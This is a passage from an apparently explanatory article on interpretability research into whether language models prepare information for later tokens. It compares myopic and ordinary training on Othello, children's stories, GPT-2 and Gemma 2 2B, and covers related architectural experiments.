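Othello is a board game in which players capture their opponent's pieces by trapping them between their own. Earlier researchers trained transformers on lists of moves and found that probes could recover the board from the hidden states, even though the lists don't describe the board directly. The recovered boards were often unreliable, especially when several boards allowed the same next moves.

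Rofin and colleagues divided the occupied squares according to whether changing the colour of the piece would change the set of legal moves. If it wouldn't, the model doesn't need that square to predict the next move. Probes recovered these squares less well, and the influence measurements suggest why. The table gives 95% intervals, with positive numbers for signals that helped the feature develop:

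| Training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| **Pre-cached** | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| **Shared** | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct signal doesn't clearly help the model represent squares that don't affect the next move. Pre-caching does, which makes sense because those squares may matter several moves later. But the shared signal appears to contribute more than pre-caching, so it would be a mistake to call the whole board representation "preparation". The measurements come from one small model and 16 central squares, and they varied considerably over the game.

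### Why the gap was larger on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is about six times the gap for GPT-2.

Most of the probed features (parts of speech and grammatical roles) were as easy to read from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones. In the ordinary models, the direct signal influenced these features much more than pre-caching did. The exception was how far through the original story a token came, which the models had to infer from the content because they saw only 64-token extracts. In the two middle layers of the ordinary models, pre-caching influenced this feature more than the direct signal did.

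The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the size of the gap:

| | Wu and colleagues, GPT-2 | Rofin and colleagues, stories |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 12 layers, states of 768 numbers | 4 layers, states of 128 numbers |
| **Training** | about 9,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| **Text** | passages from a reading-comprehension data set | simple children's stories |
| **Where the later signal stops** | at earlier hidden states | after earlier keys and values |
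| **Gap** | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The last difference in method, which may be the most important, concerns the weights that turn an earlier state into a key and a value. Wu and colleagues count these weights as part of the later position's computation, so the later loss can train them and the model can learn what to look for in earlier states. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the signal after the model has computed the keys and values. If their code works that way, the weights learn only from each position's attention to itself. The model would then be bad at using earlier states even if they contained everything it needed, and some of the 0.76 would not be due to pre-caching.

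The short training could also matter, because after 1,000 steps a model that learns more slowly may be far behind one it would nearly match with more training. The text may contribute too, since stories keep returning to the same characters and objects, and recalling them often takes several steps of attention.

Model size is a less likely explanation, because smaller models in the Pythia experiments generally had smaller gaps. By that pattern, the story models would have a smaller gap than GPT-2. Neither paper separates the other explanations from one another. Running both versions of myopic training on the same model and stories would show how much of the difference depends on where the training signal stops.

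### Are the features that read ahead pre-cached?

Retraining a large model to trace its features would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues used a shortcut for Gemma 2 2B. They took about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into separate features much as a transcoder does. For each feature, they found texts that activate it strongly, removed it at the token where it was strongest, and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

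Q(w) = total change in the later predictions / change in the next-token prediction

The measure of change is the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Q is the total change in the later predictions divided by the change in the next one. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.1 and each of ten later ones by 0.02, Q is 0.2/0.1 = 2. A high Q means that most of the feature's total effect is on later predictions. Because Q adds up the changes in several later predictions, it can be high even if the feature affects each of them no more than the next one. A feature with the same effect on all eleven predictions would have a Q of 10.

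Q ranged from 0.002 to over 13,000. A feature for the word "An" had a Q of only 0.011, while some features for program structure had very high values. Features related to code and text structure were common at both extremes. This fits the idea that predicting code requires preparation, since an opening bracket or a class definition restricts text much further on.

Q is a proxy for the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence only under simplifying assumptions, including that the model predicts its training data perfectly. Q also describes the finished model, which may use a feature for a different reason than the one that first led training to produce it.

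Rofin and colleagues then asked whether high-Q features make possible the kind of look-ahead seen in the *Future Lens* experiments. They trained linear maps from a hidden state to tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the main directions each map uses. The correlation between Q and alignment was negative at every distance, whereas it should have been positive if pre-caching explained look-ahead. The maps therefore relied more on features that mainly affect the next token.

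Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence that much of the information linear probes use to predict later tokens is there to help predict the next one, but it is weaker evidence that the model does little pre-caching. A linear map finds features that point to particular tokens, whereas a feature for being inside a class definition may affect the next fifty tokens without making any one of them easy to predict. Later layers could also use attention to read a pre-cached feature in a form that the linear map can't use.

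### What a small gap leaves open

The myopia gap compares the best models of two kinds, so it reveals little about how a particular trained model works. Suppose preparation makes one model's current predictions worse by 0.50 and its later ones better by 0.52. In another model, preparation leaves current predictions unchanged and makes later ones better by 0.02. Both are consistent with a gap of 0.02, but the first model devotes much of its computation to preparation.

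Wu and colleagues therefore also estimated how much preparing for later tokens raises the next-token loss of their trained GPT-2 model. They froze the model and trained a second network that reads the frozen model's earlier states but only has to predict the next token. Later positions read only the frozen model's states, so nothing the second network computes needs to be useful later. The second network's loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the frozen model. The difference of 0.02, called the local myopia bonus, suggests that preparing for later tokens raises this model's loss only slightly. A longer search might find a better second network, so the true increase could be larger.

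A small average can also hide large effects on a few tokens. If one token in 200 depends on preparation, and the loss on that token rises by 4 nats without it, the average rises by only 0.02 nats. Rhyme words in poems are much rarer than that in ordinary text, so a model could rely heavily on preparation for couplets without visibly changing the overall gap.

The experiments also used sequences of only 64 tokens, so they couldn't measure preparation for anything further away. Models trained on longer texts do use context from beyond that distance. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026), restricting every layer of a trained standard transformer to the nearest 64 positions raised its loss by 0.36. Much of that lost context may be breadcrumbs, but Wu and colleagues' gap doesn't include context from that far back.

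Breadcrumbs and planning can also occur together. Myopic training would reward the early representation of "accountant", because it improves the next prediction. A rhyme represented at a line break is a better candidate for pre-caching, because it usually has little effect on the first word of the new line.

### How far the results carry to larger models

If predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for space in the same state, separating them should lower the loss. Monea and colleagues tested this by adding an extra position after every token. The model predicts the next token at the extra position, while later tokens mostly read the state at the original one. Compared with a standard transformer, this lowered the loss by 0.042 at 53 million weights and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion.

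A control in the same paper indicates that the improvement grew with model size because of the extra computation, rather than because competition increased. The control has the same extra positions and uses the same amount of computation as the design with separate states, but one state does both jobs. The design with separate states beat it by 0.019 to 0.021 at all five sizes, so the benefit of separation stayed at about 0.02. Most of these figures come from a single training run per model.

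Kim went further and used separate weights for predicting the next token and for producing the states that later positions read. Those states kept information about the previous token through their last layer, but a linear probe on that layer predicted the next token only about as well as a bigram table. So when a model has separate states for later positions to read, training fills them with something quite different from a next-token prediction. Their contents can still help predict the next token, because the prediction part of the model reads them too.

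With equal compute, Kim's design beat a standard transformer by 0.074, 0.079, 0.064 and 0.042 at four sizes from 11.5 million to 327 million weights. The smaller lead at the largest size may come from details of the design, such as how it divides the layers between the two jobs. Still, the smaller lead is a reason not to extend any of these trends to models hundreds of times larger.

Changing the training task is another way to test whether a lack of signal limits preparation. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts several upcoming tokens at each position, so information about them is directly useful there. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that this hardly extended the horizon on their artificial grammar, with the shared information falling only slightly more slowly over the first ten tokens. There may have been little else worth preparing in that task.

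None of these studies covers later stages of training in which a model gets a reward for a complete answer. That reward affects the computation at every token of the answer, including tokens written long before the result, so the training signal no longer consists only of a position's own loss and the losses at later positions.

The causal evidence of planning comes mostly from models larger than the ones in the GPT-2 and story experiments, and none of these studies applied both kinds of test to the same behaviour. An experimenter could train two models of several billion weights from scratch on long texts, one normally and one myopically, and run the couplet tests on both. If the myopic model also fitted its earlier words to a coming rhyme, next-token training without pre-caching would be enough to explain that behaviour.
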